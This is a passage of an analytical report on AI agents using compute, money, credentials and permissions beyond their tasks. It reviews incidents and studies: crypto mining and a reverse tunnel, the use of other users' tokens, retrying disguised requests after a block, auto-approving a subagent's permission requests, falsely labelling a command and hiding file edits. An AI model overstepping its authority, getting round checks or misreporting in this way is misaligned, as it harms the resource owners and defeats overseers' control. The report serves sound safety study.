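A penalty also differs from a prohibition in that a large enough reward can outweigh it. In the server example, an expected penalty just above 0.45 was enough to deter the agent when success was worth 1. If the client marks the job as urgent and success is now worth 10, the expected gain rises to 5 and the expected penalty has to exceed 4.95. The other team is no more willing to lend its server than before, and most people would say the agent still needs permission, however valuable the job is.

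Rewarding the agent for the state of other people's property may not protect that property either, as a toy world in Benson-Tilsen and Soares shows. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent earns points for bits set to 1. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip a bit. When a region earns no points, the agent typically destroys nearly all the bits there for energy. When the region does earn points, the agent still either destroys nearly every bit or sets it to 1. People living there who wanted a different pattern would lose it in both cases.

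Drexler also suggests a way to avoid setting every penalty by hand. Developers could train a model on large collections of human opinions to predict what people would approve of, then use it to flag or block objectionable plans. Modern language models make this far more practical than it was in 2019. Such a model should easily predict that people would object to bank robbery. It would be less reliable when approval depends on information it lacks, such as whether the other team has agreed to share its server.

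### Long-horizon ability and "wanting"

Nate Soares, co-author of the 2016 theorems, argues that a system able to complete long tasks will also show goal-directed behaviour. He uses "wanting" in a purely behavioural sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it keeps steering towards it despite a wide range of obstacles. The world is too complicated for anyone to plan a long project fully in advance, so a system that reliably finishes such projects must be good at noticing obstacles and getting past them. Soares concludes that long-horizon ability and wanting are more or less the same thing, and that both come in degrees. He adds that the system's target might differ from the one its developers intended, and that it could treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

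Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees that a language model prompted to achieve something will suggest ways around obstacles. But a different prompt will give the same model a different goal. In his view, the usual arguments about AI risk depend on a stronger kind of wanting, which people can't control or test for. He thinks training may well produce systems that want reward, or things that consistently go with reward, but he doubts that this has much to do with task length.

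Another reply is that developers could train a system for long projects without rewarding long-term results. For example, a person could review each hour of work on a six-month project and rate how promising it looks. The system might then aim only for a good rating on its current hour. It is unclear how much worse this system would perform than one trained on the final outcome.

Soares made his argument when AI systems were poor at long tasks. Agents can now finish some jobs that take a person about a week, and they routinely work around obstacles. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because Christiano never disputed that models could do this, and people can still redirect these agents with new instructions.

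An agent can use another team's server without any lasting desire for computing power. It only has to keep pursuing its current task and treat a missing permission as an obstacle, like a missing software package. This is compatible with Drexler's more recent view that no lasting goal lies behind such behaviour. During the episode, the agent's response to a missing permission depends partly on whether it has been trained and instructed to treat staying within its authority as part of doing the task well.

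## Compute and money taken or spent beyond the task

The coding agent from the earlier example, which has 100 GPU-hours to improve a bank's fraud-detection model, could overuse its allotment by using 130 GPU-hours when nothing stops it at 100. It could divert 20 of its GPU-hours to work unrelated to fraud. Or it could gain a new resource by moving part of the job to another team's account.

Overuse, diversion and gaining a new resource all cost somebody money, but they are different kinds of evidence about the bounded-resource condition. Overuse often comes from poor planning or a missing stopping point. Diversion can leave the total at 100 hours or less, so the usage figures look normal. Only gaining a new resource counts as resource acquisition, the behavior instrumental convergence predicts.

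### The ROME incident

The best-known report of an agent misusing compute appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The paper is mostly about how the team built ROME, a language model for agents, and the software for training it, which runs many sandboxes at once and controls each one's network access. The incident takes up a few paragraphs in a section on safety data.

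Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations coming from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do many calculations to earn new coins. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the alerts kept returning at irregular times over several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs of those episodes showed the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic.

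In one instance, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard tool for controlling a computer remotely. Firewalls usually block outsiders from connecting in, but a reverse tunnel starts from the inside, and the machine at the other end can then send traffic back through it. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had set aside for training. The mining diverted compute that the project already had, while the tunnel gave the agent a new resource, network access outside the intended sandbox. Any coins it earned would also have been a new resource.

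The team's explanation is hard to interpret. It states that no prompt asked for tunnelling or mining and that neither was "required for task completion under the intended sandbox constraints". It also calls them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which suggests that they served some goal. Both statements can be true, because a resource can be helpful without being necessary, but the paper never explains what the mining would have helped with. Coins are useful for a task only if the agent can spend them before the episode ends, and the paper describes no attempt to spend any. If money couldn't raise the agent's chance of success, an ideal agent would have had no reason to mine.

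"Side effect" may be the more accurate half of the phrase. Reinforcement learning scores whole episodes, so training could have made mining more likely if an agent happened to start a mining program in a few successful episodes and the score ignored the cost of computing. This would explain why the behaviour came back even if the agent had no use for money. It wouldn't explain why the agent first started mining, and the paper doesn't test the idea.

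The paper leaves out most of what a reader would need to decide whether a person was behind the mining. The team did a statistical analysis of unsafe behaviour across all its logs but gives no counts, so it's unclear how often the mining occurred. The paper doesn't quote the prompts, the commands or the agent's reasoning. It also doesn't identify the outside address or say where the proceeds went, if there were any. Knowing who owned the wallet would be especially useful, because an employee or a known criminal group as the owner would suggest that a person was responsible.

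Readers raised several of these doubts in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*. According to the original post, the agent concluded that money would help with its task, but commenters replied that the paper gives no such motive. One also noticed that the incident appears in the part of the paper about producing training data. At that stage, stronger "teacher" models generate example episodes for ROME to learn from, so the agent that mined may not have been ROME. The paper's references to reinforcement learning, however, suggest that it was ROME.

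Another commenter quoted a post on X and attributed it to Alibaba. According to the post, the team had asked a model to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and the model simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. Monitoring reportedly caught this immediately, and nothing left the sandbox. By this account, the model was doing its assigned job in a misguided way and wasn't trying to earn anything. But that is hard to reconcile with the paper, in which the team at first mistook the activity for an ordinary security breach, the traffic reached an outside address, and the alerts recurred. The post might describe only one episode, or a different incident.

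News coverage did little to settle the matter. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the story to a wide audience in March but relied on the paper. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* offers no independent check either, because its public cases all come from Anthropic and OpenAI documents. If the paper is right, the sandbox failed to contain the agent, which counts against the enforcement reading. The incident is much weaker evidence about incentives, because nobody has shown that the agent stood to gain.

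The team responded by building training tasks with temptations and traps. In one type, a code-editing job steers the agent towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The team then produced example episodes in which the agent avoids the unsafe action, for later training.

### Processes with no stopping point

Overuse can start with an ordinary request. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) kept six agents running for two weeks in February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted shell. Four ran on the Kimi K2.5 model and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Software prompted the agents every 30 minutes to check for anything that needed attention, and they could schedule their own jobs. Each agent had an owner, but twenty researchers could message it and were encouraged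 to try to break it.

One researcher, who wasn't the owner, tried four times to get an agent called Ash into an endless loop:

- **Watching files:** The researcher asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped.
- **Watching a file that it also edits:** Ash had to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that same file. It started two background programs, neither of which had any condition for stopping, and announced that the setup was complete.
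- **Talking to another agent:** Ash and an agent called Flux compared notes on their projects. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a twin and began posting its source code, but it sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
- **Relaying messages:** The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a thought and a new question. They continued for about an hour, designed a protocol for working together, and then shut down the scheduled jobs behind the exchange.

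The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports instead that the relay lasted at least nine days and used roughly 60,000 tokens. The figure of an hour is probably more reliable because it comes from the researchers' own web report, which links to the original logs.

The file-editing test shows that an agent can understand a problem without acting on it. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later. But it left the two existing programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

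Storage use could also grow without limit. A researcher asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. After the tenth, the email server stopped working properly. The attachments came to about 100 MB, or 0.5% of one agent's disk space, so the mail system probably failed long before the disk was full. The agents hadn't warned their owner about the growing files.

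Two of Drexler's bounds, time and resources, are separate in these cases. An agent can finish its task, report success and stop while a program it started keeps using the machine, with no further decision by the agent. Limiting how long the agent runs would therefore not always limit how long its programs use resources.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures and did not estimate how often they occur. Their setup also went against the security advice for OpenClaw, the software they used, which isn't designed for untrusted people to instruct an agent. None of the looping or storage cases involved getting a new machine or more disk space. The agents seldom used their ability to schedule work unprompted, and usually asked people for detailed instructions instead.

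### Spending without approval

An agent that can log in to a shop may be able to spend its user's money even when the user only wants information. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that used websites on a person's behalf, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He gave it his address and logins for grocery delivery services. In under ten minutes, Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31, including delivery, according to his column as recorded in the AI Incident Database.

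Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was not the only time it had failed to ask. The safeguard relied on the agent to ask, and when it didn't, Fowler's logins were enough to complete the purchase. Fowler had provided those logins for a search, so Operator diverted access he had already given. There is no evidence that Operator recognised it was exceeding its authority.

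OpenAI has since tightened these requirements. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that ChatGPT's agent asks for permission before making a purchase and that OpenAI has trained it to refuse bank transfers. Similar complaints about shopping agents continue, though some are thinly sourced. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a second-hand account in Ukrainian, describes an agent that ordered a swimsuit with a shopper's refund money, without her confirmation, when she wanted help choosing a replacement for one she had returned.

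A case at OpenAI on 26 June 2026 comes much closer to what the theory predicts. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an internal research model whose job was to update a cryptocurrency trading app. To test the app, the model needed to pay fees on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network. It tried and failed to get free tokens, so it used a wallet that already contained some, without permission. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, points out that the model also left the spending out of its report.

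The tokens had little real-world value, so the financial harm was slight. The case is still stronger evidence about incentives than ROME's, because the resource was clearly connected to the task. The model couldn't pay for the test without tokens, and the attempt to get them legitimately had failed. Although the task was limited and would have ended once the app worked, it gave the model a use for someone else's tokens.

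Running a business is different because the task is to make money. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The agent has to order stock before it runs out, pay for refilling the machines and avoid letting products expire, and the benchmark measures whether its decisions produce lasting returns. The job has a fixed end and costs, but more profit is always better, so it lacks the bounded results that Drexler expects of a typical service. The agent can still act only through the simulator's business controls. A good score shows skill at making money but reveals little about whether the agent would respect a spending limit.

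### Keeping to a budget

In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) tested spending limits more directly. They gave 12 models a digital wallet and 80 tasks that involved buying data from simulated sellers. Each task had a budget, typically a few cents, and the agent had to submit an expense report. The payments were real transfers of USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar per unit.

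In the 27 tasks about buying data within a budget, the agents succeeded in 304 of 324 runs, and seven of the 12 models passed all 27. Across all 80 tasks, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 and made no payment or budget errors. The agents failed 175 of all 960 runs, most commonly because they paid twice for the same thing or paid more than the listed price. The list of main causes doesn't include exceeding the total budget.

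An agent can stay within its budget and still spend badly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every budget task but only about a quarter of the tasks with dishonest sellers. When sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times it was asked, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine times.

Good spending can be hard to define. In one comparison, Sonnet and Opus had each spent 1.2 cents of a 2.4-cent budget when a seller demanded a second payment of 0.1 cents for a document. Sonnet paid and finished at 1.3 cents. Opus refused, bought the document from a different seller for 1 cent and finished at 2.2 cents. The benchmark passed Opus and failed Sonnet. A client who wanted honest accounts might agree with that result, but one who cared only about the total would have preferred Sonnet's choice.

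The budgets also left out the largest expense, running the model. In a separate set of 76 research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of 0.68 cents per question on data, which the budget covered, and $2.20 on running the model, more than 300 times as much. An agent can therefore satisfy the use reading for one resource while the client pays far more for another. Chen and colleagues scored only one run per model on each task, and their company operates the service through which all the models ran.

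To manage a budget over a long job, an agent has to predict how much it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested this skill in five models in use in mid-2026. The models pushed boxes in a puzzle, answered questions by searching, fixed software and managed a simulated warehouse. The researchers recorded each run without a budget constraint, then replayed it up to various points and asked the same model to give a range for the resources it still needed or to declare the task impossible.

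In all four settings, every model underestimated the budget it still needed more often than it overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still put the chance of finishing above 70% after using 60% of the budget. They usually recognised the problem only in the last fifth of the budget. Stopping whenever a model declared a task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

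The experiment measures forecasting, so it doesn't show whether agents obey a limit, but poor forecasts make a limit harder to obey. The bank's agent can ask for 30 more GPU-hours in good time only if it realises after 80 hours that 100 won't be enough. An agent that wrongly expects to finish within its allotment has little reason to seek outside resources early on. It may then discover the shortage when the allotment is nearly gone and waiting for an answer would interrupt the work.

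Developers can train agents to use resources more carefully. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents to work within a limit on steps, tokens or requests to other software, and tells them after each turn how much they have left. Each agent manages only one of these resources at a time, and the total stays fixed throughout the episode. The tests covered two sizes of one model family in simulated environments, and the paper concludes that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

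An agent can slightly exceed its limits even when software enforces a cutoff. In *GateTruth* (2026), which tests models on hardware design, the software checks tokens, time and tool use only between actions. If an agent has 5,000 tokens left and its next response takes 20,000, it finishes 15,000 over the limit before the software stops it. A command that runs for hours can exceed the time limit in the same way.

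## Credentials and permissions the agent was not given

A client can compare an agent's spending with a budget, but software that checks a password only checks whether it is correct, not whether the agent should have it. To judge whether an agent overreached, someone has to compare its actions with what people had allowed, and those people may never have stated what they allowed.

### Access and authority

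An agent has access to an account if it can log in, but its authority to use the account comes from whoever assigned the task. Nobody can pass on more authority than they have. An employee with no right to see the company's payroll can't authorise an agent to open it, even if the agent has a working password.

An agent's authority usually includes some room for initiative, since a company that hands over a day's work doesn't want to approve every file the agent opens. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) measures overreach by how far an agent "knowingly" goes beyond the scope its user intended, and one of its examples is using resources that nobody meant the agent to have. A reasonable test is whether both the user and the resource's owner would approve the step if they saw it in advance. If the agent can't tell whether they would, it can usually ask.

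The presence of a key in an agent's working folder is weak evidence that the agent has permission to use it. Suppose the agent moving a company's website to a new database finds two valid keys in its folder. One opens the old database, and the agent can't move the data without it. An employee left the other there by accident, and it opens the marketing team's email service, which has nothing to do with the job.

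The company might also have started the agent under an administrator account because that was quicker than choosing individual permissions. The agent can then install the new database, as the company wants, but it can also read everyone's salary. If it reads the salaries when the task doesn't require it, it overreaches without acquiring any new access. The system would treat this as normal use.

A colleague's token is a clearer case. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and the system uses it to identify who is acting. If the agent uses a colleague's token, the records will show the colleague making the agent's changes. Even if the client has exactly the same rights as the colleague, the client isn't entitled to let the agent act as the colleague.

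An agent with administrator rights can sometimes change its own permissions, for example by adding itself to the group that can read customers' payment details. But companies set up permission systems so that someone other than the requester decides whether to grant access, and an agent that approves its own request takes that decision away from them. It would be different if the client had asked the agent to set up the permissions.

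An agent can request wider access without overreaching if it describes its need honestly, asks someone with the authority to decide, and waits for an answer. If the security team refuses and the agent then asks a less careful colleague, the agent has started to work around the limit.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It had 44 entries in June 2026, and the count was still 44 in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, published after a later incident in which agents used credentials against the AI company Hugging Face. The list also includes faked results and escapes from test environments, so the total does not show how often agents used credentials they were not given.

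Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, three come from an OpenAI blog post and 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on the abilities and behaviour of its new Claude models. Thirteen of those 21 are in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, seven in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, and one in the card for Claude Opus 4.6.

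METR grades each incident separately for overreach and for deception, which covers anything the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier of overreach, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. In higher tiers, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it could resist people who were actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incidents within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably.

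These grades don't measure harm, so an agent that uses a colleague's token to fix a spelling mistake could get the same overreach grade as one that uses it to delete a project. The grades also depend partly on a Claude model's judgement of incidents that, at least in the public cases, mostly involve other Claude models.

Twenty-five of the 44 incidents involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the catalogue could only include incidents that somebody had caught, which makes this conclusion less reassuring.

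METR acknowledges that it relies mostly on what companies choose to publish, and that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or never noticed. Many public descriptions are too brief to grade with confidence. METR also didn't select cases from its own tests at random. It found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, included the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review, and left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. We therefore can't use the figure of 25 in 44 to estimate how often overreaching agents are also deceptive, and the large number of Anthropic cases may mainly reflect how much Anthropic publishes.

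### A token that belonged to someone else

The clearest credential case comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. During internal use, someone asked the model to make a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) on GitHub. The model couldn't because it wasn't logged in. It searched for another way, found a personal access token that someone had left on an internal system, and used it despite knowing that it belonged to a different user. Anthropic doesn't report what the model told its own user afterwards.

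The task was tightly bounded, with one pull request and a clear end. The model had no chance of completing it with only its assigned resources, and the incentive to acquire something is clearest in that situation. But it could have asked the user to log in, which would probably have worked too, so using the token saved little more than a short wait. For an agent that weighed the options carefully, even a small penalty for using other people's tokens would have made asking the better choice. Training may not teach a model to consider asking, since many training tasks have nobody available to answer.

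A second case from the same card is harder to judge. The model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool for this. On the computer it was running on, where it had deliberately broad permissions, it found a token for the messaging service Slack. It used the token to ask a Slack bot its question in a public channel, from its user's account. The bot was meant to answer questions about the knowledge base, and the user might well have agreed to this. But the user's colleagues would have seen a message that appeared to come from the user, who hadn't written it. Anthropic lists both cases as irresponsible ways of acquiring tokens.

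The model also ignored at least one written warning. To use a feature of an internal tool in an unsupported way, it had to switch on a setting whose name included "DO_NOT_USE_FOR_SOMETHING_ELSE_OR_YOU_WILL_BE_FIRED".

Staff reported these cases themselves, so Anthropic also had an older model check about a tenth of Opus 4.6's actions in internal coding work. The check found occasional further cases in which Opus 4.6 gathered tokens aggressively, and some in which it used overly broad permissions after narrower ones had failed, but nothing more serious.

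### Permissions that software had refused

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of customers in April 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, earlier versions that staff used during development went further than Opus 4.6. In several cases, they obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, including ones for messaging services, the systems that store Anthropic's code, and the Anthropic API, which other software uses to run Claude models. An agent could use an API credential to run more models. Occasionally, the attempts came after the harness had explicitly warned the model not to work around an obstacle.

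In one case, the model tried to launch a process with higher permissions than it had. An automatic check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocked the attempt. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then disguised the request and tried again, and a further check stopped it. Because the model had just agreed with the limit, there is less doubt than in most incidents about whether it knew where its limits were.

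In another case, the software blocked the model from running without permission checks. The model then started a second agent with the normal checks in place and arranged for that agent's permission requests to be approved automatically. The checks still ran, but no person saw the requests, so the model was in effect granting the permissions itself.

The card gives the agent's own explanation in one case. The user had told the model to stick to read-only actions, meaning that it could look at things but not change them. The model needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, so it tried to post one and falsely labelled the command as a rehearsal that wouldn't post anything. When the system denied the command, the model claimed that the attempt had been an accident.

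The extra permission in this case was tiny, and one stray comment would have done little harm. The false label is more troubling, because a person skimming the log would probably have believed it. In another incident, the model found a way to edit files without permission, then took steps to keep its changes out of the project's history. These cases show why METR grades deception separately, since how much an agent takes can be very different from how much it hides.

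Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents of all kinds in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. It adjusted the training several times in response and describes the final model as greatly improved, though not completely free of the problem. The clearest theme in staff feedback on the final version was that the model kept going when it should have stopped and waited for a person.

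### Getting access to finish the job

The Mythos Preview card also reports that the model most often tried to get around restrictions when it lacked the access it needed or when an outage or bug had made the task impossible. If its sandbox was too restrictive for the task, it sometimes tried to restart the job with looser permissions, and if it had no credentials for Slack or GitHub, it sometimes looked for some. Attempts to get around restrictions made up less than 0.01% of the model's responses in Anthropic's internal monitoring, and many of them failed.

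The theory predicts this pattern when an agent can't complete a task with the resources it was assigned. Anthropic is fairly confident that the incidents were attempts to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, and it found no sign of a hidden goal. METR, which looked at a wider set of companies, similarly found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them or appear to finish them. But outside artificial scenarios, it knows of no agent that took egregious steps to gain long-term power.

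This partly supports Drexler, because none of these agents seems to have gathered resources for its own future use. But even a single pull request gave Opus 4.6 a reason to acquire someone else's token, which the incentive reading rules out.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, match the Mythos Preview incidents to a list of warning signs for losing control of AI. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), they class the credential searches and the attempts to raise permissions as "Unauthorized Resource Acquisition". They also point out that control can fail even when there is no strong evidence of hidden goals.

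Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company checked the model's training tasks for, among other things, whether acquiring resources or influence would help a model earn a high reward. No task scored highly, and staff who read the highest-scoring ones found nothing concerning. Yet during training the model occasionally got past network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut, so extra access was useful in at least some of the tasks. A check for large-scale power-seeking could easily miss a task in which the useful resource is one blocked download. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before training missed some problematic tasks.

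Testing before release also missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic held the first usable version back for 24 hours while several teams examined it, and they found no reason to stop its internal use. The most serious incidents appeared only later, in real work, during long sessions on networked computers. Anthropic says testing missed them because such sessions are hard to imitate in its automated tests.

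### Irregular's simulated company

The security company Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, recreated some of these conditions for *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026). It built a network with real servers and applications for a fictional company called MegaCorp, then gave routine office jobs to agents running on publicly available models. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned hacking or security.

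In one test by Irregular, an agent ran a backup server and downloaded files for employees. A malicious user asked the agent for a file containing harmful software, and the server's security software blocked the download. The agent was likely to refuse then, but in some runs it continued. In the run Irregular describes in detail, the agent tried to switch off the protection but lacked the rights. It then looked through the folder that held its own tools and found an administrator's password in a file unrelated to downloads. It used the password to turn off the protection and completed the download.

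In the case of the key in the working folder, the company had told the agent to use the tools there, so the agent had the authority to open the files. That authority didn't extend to using the password, because the agent had just learned that its own account couldn't change the security settings.

A second experiment involved no malicious user. An employee asked a research system when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, and the answer was in a document that only administrators could open. The agent doing the search correctly reported that it couldn't continue because of the restriction, but the lead agent supervising it wouldn't accept this. In one run, the lead agent announced a "CODE RED" and claimed that the board was furious, although nobody had mentioned the board. The searching agent then exploited a security flaw to get administrator access and delivered the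 document's contents.

The employee had no right to read that document and so couldn't have authorised anyone else to read it. The agent responded correctly at first but later broke in.

In a third experiment, another malicious user asked two agents to publish a post containing a password. The agents usually refused, but in some runs they hid the password from the software checking for it.

### How much do urgent instructions explain?

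MegaCorp told its backup agent "Don't accept errors for any reason", and told its lead agent not to take no for an answer and to have its subagents work around obstacles creatively. Irregular argues that developers often write forceful prompts like these because they make agents more successful, and lists them among the factors that appear to contribute to the behaviour.

The experiments can't show how large the contribution was, because Irregular doesn't report how many runs it did or which models it used, and it describes no comparison runs with neutral instructions. The backup agent gave the urgency of the downloads as its reason for using the password. That fits Irregular's explanation, but the reason a model gives for an action may not be what caused it. In its risk assessment, METR put little weight on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour in general. Irregular's results are best read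 as evidence that such incidents can happen in a plausible office set-up.

Some of the instructions could also have confused the agent about its authority. MegaCorp had both ordered it to accept no errors and installed the software that produced the error. A sensible employee would assume that the specific block overrode the general order, and would check with someone if the download was urgent.

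Anthropic's tests are a better comparison because they used the same tasks with different instructions. On coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions and 23% of the time when the prompt discouraged cheating and asked the model to report an unreasonable task. So the wording matters a good deal, though these tests compared a cautious prompt with a plain one, and cheating on a coding problem isn't the same as using someone's password.

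Instructions worked less well when the model used a computer through a graphical interface. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 often found unapproved ways around broken or impossible tasks even when its instructions discouraged this. Mythos Preview did so less often and responded more to the instructions, according to Anthropic.

Pushy prompts also can't account for every case outside the laboratory. Anthropic mentions no urgent instruction in the GitHub incident, although it doesn't reproduce the prompt. Irregular cites that incident and one other from real use, taken from a Reddit post. In the second, a coding agent trying to stop a web server was asked for authentication and found another way to get full administrator rights. Irregular also doubts that developers can fix the problem by adding a line such as "be creative but not malicious" to the prompt. An agent that treats an access restriction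 as a technical fault may not consider it malicious to bypass it.

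## Launching subagents as part of a task

In one of Irregular's tests, a subagent broke into a restricted document while its orchestrator was pressing it for results. An orchestrator divides a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines their results. Coding agents now widely support this arrangement, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in March.

The work of subagents is a resource, but launching one is normally part of the assignment and doesn't count as resource acquisition, because the product's developer has usually provided a way to do it. It would count if an agent had no such option and used an API key it had found to start another agent from the shell. Agents can also enlist agents they didn't launch, which raises separate problems.

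### How a launch works

Suppose a client asks Claude Code why an online shop has become slow. The server logs would fill the agent's context window, so it gives them to a subagent. The launch goes roughly as follows, according to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026:

1. The orchestrator's list of actions includes one that starts a subagent. The orchestrator outputs this action, usually names the kind of subagent it wants, and can also choose the model.
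2. It writes a brief, such as "find every request that took more than two seconds and report which pages were involved".
3. The harness starts a separate loop with a fresh context window. The subagent gets the brief, its own standing instructions and usually the project's instruction files, but not the client's conversation with the orchestrator.
4. The subagent searches the logs, runs commands and reacts to the results, like any other agent.
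5. It writes a final report, which the harness passes to the orchestrator. The log lines and failed searches stay in the subagent's own context.

Claude Code also offers a variant called a fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation and so needs less explanation.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models act as orchestrators, describes each launch as a choice of the subagent's role, model, tools, and context, which includes the brief. Nobody fixes the set of subagents before the work begins, so a client who gives the instruction can't tell whether two agents will work on it or fifty.

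The orchestrator may even write the subagent's limits. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes two actions that the Chinese company Moonshot AI gave its Kimi K2.5 model for delegating. One creates a type of subagent from a name and instructions defining its "role, capabilities, and boundaries". The other gives that subagent a task.

### What a subagent inherits

In Claude Code, a subagent gets most of the orchestrator's tools by default, including the shell, but it doesn't get the tool for asking the client a question. If one of its actions needs permission, the request appears in the client's main session with the subagent's name on it. A client who grants permission for the rest of the session grants it to the orchestrator too, even if only the subagent asked.

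Clients can define subagents with narrower tool access. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a July version of the documentation, gives the example of a code reviewer that can only read and search files. Such a restriction is easy to get wrong because a subagent without file-editing tools can still change files if it has a shell.

The main session mostly determines how strict a subagent's permission checks are. If the client has switched off most checks in the main session, they are off for every subagent, even one whose definition specifies stricter checks. A subagent's definition also can't switch off checks that are on in the main session.

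Instructions can also fail to reach a subagent. Suppose the client told the orchestrator an hour ago not to touch the payment records. The subagent never saw that message, so it knows about the limit only if the orchestrator put it in the brief or someone wrote it in the project's instruction files. If neither happened and the subagent changes a payment record, it has exceeded its authority without knowing it, which isn't overreach. The orchestrator knew about the limit but never touched the records, so someone checking each agent's log separately might find nothing wrong with either.

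Some of Claude Code's built-in subagents also skip most of the instruction files to save time and money. Anthropic advises clients to restate in their request any rule these subagents must follow.

The report a subagent returns carries a different risk, because the subagent may have read a web page containing malicious instructions. Claude Code labels the report as the subagent's words and tells the orchestrator that any approval in it doesn't come from the client. It also flags text that imitates system messages, but this check doesn't determine whether the content is malicious.

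### From prompts to software limits

Anthropic described an early system of this kind in June 2025, in an article about its Claude app's research feature. A lead agent running on Claude Opus 4 planned each search and launched Claude Sonnet 4 subagents to look for information in parallel. In Anthropic's internal tests, this system did 90.2% better on research tasks than a single Opus 4 agent, according to ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude*.

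Constellation Research reports that agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so adding subagents nearly quadrupled token use. ZenML adds that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that multi-agent systems work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from the larger token budget, and a single agent with the same budget might have closed part of the gap.

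This is a problem for the strong version of the bounded-resource condition, in which a service has no use for more resources. Answering a research question is a bounded task, but using more compute produced better answers.

According to passages that Willison quotes, agents in early versions of the system also launched too many subagents, sometimes 50 for a simple query. Some searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist or distracted each other with constant updates. Anthropic responded mainly by improving the prompts.

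Prompts still influence how much an agent delegates, but products now add limits in software. By default, Claude Code allows 20 subagents to run at once and lets them nest three layers deep, so a subagent can launch subagents that launch others. When 20 are running, the next launch fails and the model receives an error message with an instruction not to retry. Clients can change both limits, and the limit of 20 doesn't apply in a mode called ultracode. Anthropic doesn't limit the total number of subagents a session can launch.

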